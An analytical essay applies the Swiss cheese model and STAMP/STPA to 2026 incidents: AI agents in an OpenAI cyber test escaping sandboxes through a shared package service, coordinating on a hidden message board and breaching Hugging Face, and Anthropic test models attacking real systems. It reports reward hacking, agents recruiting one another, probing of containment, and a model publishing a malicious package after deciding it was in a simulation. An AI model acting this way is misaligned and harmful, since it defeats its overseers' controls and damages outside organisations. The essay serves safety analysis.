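| Separation of agents | Keep each agent working alone | All agents could write to the package service |
| Network limits | Keep agents off the internet | The package service had flaws that nobody knew about |
| Monitoring | Tell staff about dangerous behaviour | No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the test |
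| Incident response | Stop a dangerous run | The run continued on June 27, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| Hugging Face's defences | Keep intruders out | Users' login details were exposed online, and its systems had flaws |

The advice on June 27 is the clearest active failure. The missing monitor, the shared service and the faulty rewards are latent conditions, which OpenAI could have found earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of trouble or failed to act on them.

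Counting seven layers would overstate the protection, because several holes had a common cause. The package service could defeat both the separation of agents and the network limits. Three other gaps arose because this was a research test. OpenAI left out the filters on purpose, its review of risky actions was part of its products, and its monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work. The test therefore lacked protections that would have applied to a customer's request.

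Any one of several changes would have stopped the attack in the form it took. If OpenAI had kept ExploitGym off after July 6, the runs that attacked Hugging Face would not have started. If it had cut off the package service earlier, instead of on July 20, it would have closed the route the agents used to leave their sandboxes.

Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended the agents' control of the package service sooner, but by itself it probably would not have prevented the July attack, because the July agents used a different flaw and built a new board. To prevent that attack, OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests off until it understood the agents' behaviour.

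OpenAI believes better monitoring would have helped. It says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert is useful only if someone then stops the run, and the staff who received the June alert did not stop it.

OpenAI also tested its product safeguards after the event. The instructions and software that surround its models in products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. The original test was meant to show what the models could do without filters, so restoring the filters would have defeated its purpose, though clearer instructions might not have.

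The Swiss cheese model gives no way to rank these repairs, because if each failure was necessary for the accident, repairing any one of them would have prevented it. OpenAI tried one kind of repair on July 5 and 6, when it blocked the routes it knew about, removed the login that new agents had shared and restricted what they could ask of the service. But agents searched for new holes, like the chatbot user who tries fifty wordings. They were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, about three hours after the earliest new runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began.

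### STAMP and STPA

Leveson offered STAMP as an alternative to models like Reason's. To explain an accident, investigators using STAMP ask why the controllers failed to keep a process within safe limits. A controller is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that directs a process. It takes control actions, receives feedback, and chooses its next action based on its model of the process. In the chatbot example, the managers who shortened the reviewer's time limit were controllers. The feedback they received was a shorter queue, which misled them about how safe the product was.

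STPA turns this idea into a method for analysing a system before anything goes wrong. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which Kroll and colleagues describe as system states that can lead to a loss. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next, the analyst lists the control actions that would be unsafe, and finally asks why a controller might take them.

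An unsafe control action can take four forms:

- A controller doesn't take an action that safety requires.
- A controller takes an action that creates a hazard.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller ends an action too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson has a separate method, CAST, for investigating accidents, but STPA's four forms are also convenient for sorting the decisions that preceded one.

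### Reading the attack as a loss of control

For the attack on Hugging Face, a simplified control structure has four controllers above the agents.

| Controller | What it could do | Feedback it had | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Reward or penalise behaviour | Scores on tasks | Whether the model had earned each score fairly |
| Network controls | Allow or refuse requests | Individual requests | What the agents were doing together |
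| On-call responders | Advise on stopping a run, shut down a service | Alerts about unusual network activity | A continuous view of the agents' reasoning |
| Incident response leaders | Decide how far a response should go | Evidence of a compromised service | The existence and importance of the message board |

The last row shows most clearly what a Swiss cheese drawing can miss. The responders on June 27 had already identified the message board and linked it to ExploitGym, and a team had seen similar activity in May. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They treated the event as a break-in on one service and repaired that service, which was sensible given what they knew. A Swiss cheese drawing would show monitoring and incident response as two slices with a hole in each, but the fault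 lay between them, because information held by people at one level did not reach the people at another level who needed it.

All four forms of unsafe control action appear in the case.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Required but not taken | Nobody ordered the run to stop on June 27 |
| Taken, and hazardous | The training process rewarded agents that got round obstacles by improper means |
| Too late | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on July 19, six days after the attack had ended |
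| Ended too soon | OpenAI's pause in testing lasted only until July 7 |

Some of this sorting is a matter of judgement. An analyst could call the restart a hazardous action instead of a pause that ended too soon. The label matters less than the question of what someone should have known before approving the restart. OpenAI doesn't say who approved it or what they had to confirm first.

This reading is most useful for showing how two layers, training and containment, weakened each other. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one run, probing of the surrounding infrastructure also increased. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. The model behind most of the July attack had been trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Weak containment had let agents succeed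 by breaking the rules, training had reinforced that behaviour, and the resulting model was probably more inclined to test its containment.

The Swiss cheese drawing has nothing that represents a loop like this. The loop also explains why the repair in early July achieved so little. OpenAI erased the messages on the old board, but the model kept what it had learned in training. OpenAI doesn't show how much of the July behaviour came from that earlier training. It says only that the training likely made the idea of using the package service as a message board more obvious to the agents.

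An analyst using STPA before the attack could also easily have missed that the agents directed one another. The obvious control structure has people and software at the top and agents at the bottom, shown only as things to be controlled. According to Wijk and colleagues, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents worked as recruiters and persuaded others with little time left to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. Kroll and colleagues warn that designers' assumptions may cover fewer behaviours than the real system can produce, and this applies to drawing a control structure as much as to drawing slices.

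### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". The international reports use nearly the same wording, and the conclusion fits the Swiss cheese reading. OpenAI's list of changes fits that reading less consistently.

| Change | Reading that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes, with separate network limits at two levels | Aligned holes |
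| Removing the package service from the research environment | Both |
| Monitoring of reasoning during training and testing | Both, as an extra layer and as feedback for responders |
| Regular attacks on its own controls by its own models | Both |
| Set levels of misbehaviour at which staff intervene in a training run | Loss of control |
| Rules on what staff must escalate, and on who may pause work or approve a restart | Loss of control |

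The list of holes points most directly to stronger barriers, but OpenAI also needed to change its reporting lines. Better sandboxes alone would not have given it a clearer way to decide whether a suspicious run should continue. Changing only the reporting lines would have given responders better information but left agents able to reach the internet through a package service.

Unclear authority and poor communication are latent conditions, and the fuller versions of Reason's model would have led an investigator to them. But the control reading is more specific, because it requires the investigator to identify who needed which information before which decision. It also leads to the loop between training and containment, which an investigator looking for latent conditions might record as two separate weaknesses.

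OpenAI itself seems to have moved beyond simply counting barriers to considering how they depend on one another. It warns that groups of agents can combine weaknesses into routes that someone assessing each weakness separately may not see. It also aims to ensure that a supporting service can't be used to bypass the other protections.

OpenAI's published plan leaves out an easy repair, which is to check that the tasks in a test can be solved. Impossible tasks drove much of the cheating, so removing them would have left less for every other layer to stop. Kroll and colleagues' advice to design hazards out of a system points to this repair more directly than either a list of slices or a control diagram. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to make this check.

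### When the test is the source of harm

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation. The earliest incident was in April.

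The models were looking for a flag in a fictional network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

Developers run such tests to discover what a model can do before they release it, so the tests are a safeguard. In these incidents, the tests created both the hazard and the opportunity, because Anthropic had instructed the models to break into something and had removed the filters that would normally have stopped them. This is a clear example of the idea behind the hot cheese model, that a defence can add danger.

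A shortage of layers explains much of what happened. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It listed three layers it should have had: clear limits in the instructions, a check that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene in real time. Any of the three might have prevented the harm. The usual advice to add more slices was correct here, and reaching that conclusion didn't require a theory of feedback.

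The instructions also added to the danger. Telling a model that it had no internet access would have been harmless in a sealed sandbox, but in an open one it gave the model a reason to ignore evidence that its targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. In STAMP's terms, the model was a controller with a false picture of the process, part of which came from Anthropic.

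Anthropic's new guidance reflects this. The company asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording sets a limit that still applies if the sandbox fails to block access. A Swiss cheese analysis that only counted the instructions as a slice would not show this difference.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system but carried on. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it reached the same conclusion and stopped. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models but warns that the comparisons were not controlled. The tasks also differed, so the results can't show how reliable this last layer is.

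### Whether one testing partner was a common cause

Incidents at Meta and Google also involved Irregular, which raises the possibility of a common cause across companies. If several developers send their models to one testing company, a mistake in its standard set-up could expose all of them at once. Each developer might believe it had an independent outside check, while all the checks depended on the same machines and staff.

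A shared partner is not enough to establish a common cause across the companies. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which may have been peculiar to the two of them. A common cause would require the same faulty set-up or habit of communication to appear in the other companies' incidents too. Anthropic's three incidents are better evidence of a common cause within one company, because internet access that was supposed to be absent played a part in all of them.

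Testing with safeguards switched off could explain more of the incidents than Irregular's misconfiguration. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had all switched off filters to measure what models could do. The institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. It had given the model internet access on purpose, so the misconfiguration can't explain that case. In the incidents at all three organisations, a capable model had a goal, fewer safeguards than usual and some way to reach the outside world.

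Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices, which include checking the sandbox before each test and having a monitor that can end the exercise. This should help address a cause that no single company could remove by improving its own sandboxes, because it lies in practices common across the field.

### The case for more layers

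In *AI Safety*, a short paper from September, Lu and Bengio (2026) use the same incidents to argue for defence in depth. Qinghua Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the international reports. They argue that developers need defence in depth because a failure in one layer often interacts with failures in others. Kroll and colleagues also stress interactions, but they count the Swiss cheese model among the ideas that safety science has moved beyond.

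Lu and Bengio attribute the failures to the model, the system around it, or both. Model failures include reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the intended task), while system failures include weak permissions and poor monitoring. They propose that a supervising model predict the consequences of an agent's planned action, and that separate checks establish whether the agent has permission and whether the target is the right one. The surrounding software can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe alternative.

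For the supervising model, they suggest Scientist AI, the non-agentic design that Bengio has helped develop. Its training would not reward predictions for their effects on the world, which is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. They also propose a silent monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't detect or influence it.

The argument that interactions are a reason to add layers is sound when layers are missing, as they were at Anthropic. It is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had added another barrier that relied on the same package service, the agents could have defeated it along with the others. Extra layers can also create new interactions. Lu and Bengio partly allow for this by asking for controls that are "heterogeneous and partially independent", a more realistic aim than full independence.

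Lu and Bengio's proposal is also closer to STAMP than the label "defence in depth" suggests, because it has controllers, control actions and several channels of feedback. Its silent monitor directly addresses the problem of an agent that changes its behaviour because someone is watching. Lu and Bengio therefore disagree with the critics less about the design than about what to call it. A developer could draw the plan as either a stack or a control structure, though the stack would leave out most of what makes the plan interesting.

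Lu and Bengio's account is less helpful on human decisions. In discussing inadequate monitoring, they write that OpenAI noticed forbidden activity in May and that tests continued until monitoring triggered a wider investigation on July 19. This omits the alerts of June 27 and July 5, and the restart on July 7. Alerts reached people before the attack, and those people's decisions mattered at least as much as the quality of the alerts. Lu and Bengio want governance to support accountability and let organisations share evidence, but the controls in their plan act mainly on the agent, so a company could build all of them and still restart a test too soon.

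### How far these cases can be trusted

Hindsight affects both readings. The June 27 alert looks decisive to anyone who knows what followed, but the person on call didn't know. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Hindsight also affects its claim that its current monitor would have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI extended that monitoring after studying the attack, so it isn't very surprising that it would catch the same attack.

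The companies also controlled much of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. Their work is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and why, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions on June 27 and July 7 and of the changes in training.

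Wijk and colleagues disclose other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this influenced some drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions. Because the transcripts were long, they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them.

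The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. An investigation like this could test whether training and containment had weakened each other at OpenAI.

A company's explanation of its own incidents can also change quickly. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it called them a failure of operational security and also named two alignment problems: reasoning that protected a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. An investigator who applied the Swiss cheese model in July might have left out alignment as a layer.

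The cases are few and similar. Most involve models that had been told to attack something and had their usual filters switched off, so they provide little evidence of how a public chatbot's filters and reviewers fail together. Lu and Bengio mention a more ordinary case, which ABC News reported in Australia and which neither a faulty sandbox nor a missing test filter explains. A man asked an agent whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. It cancelled the booking of the person at the front of the queue, though he had not told it to remove anyone, and it couldn't undo the change.

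There is also no count of the accidents that layers prevented. Anthropic's review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is the closest available figure to an accident rate. If Anthropic had checked only a random 1% of those runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. But the figure doesn't show how many of the other runs would have done harm if a safeguard had not stopped them. Companies report a safeguard's successes only as part of an account of a failure. For example, OpenAI's rebuilt package service blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, and the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package removed it after about an hour.

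People who read the attack on Hugging Face as aligned holes or as a loss of control already know how it ended. A fairer comparison would start with the plans of a testing environment before any incident. One team could list the environment's layers and their likely holes, and another could draw its control structure. Someone could later compare both teams' warnings with what went wrong.
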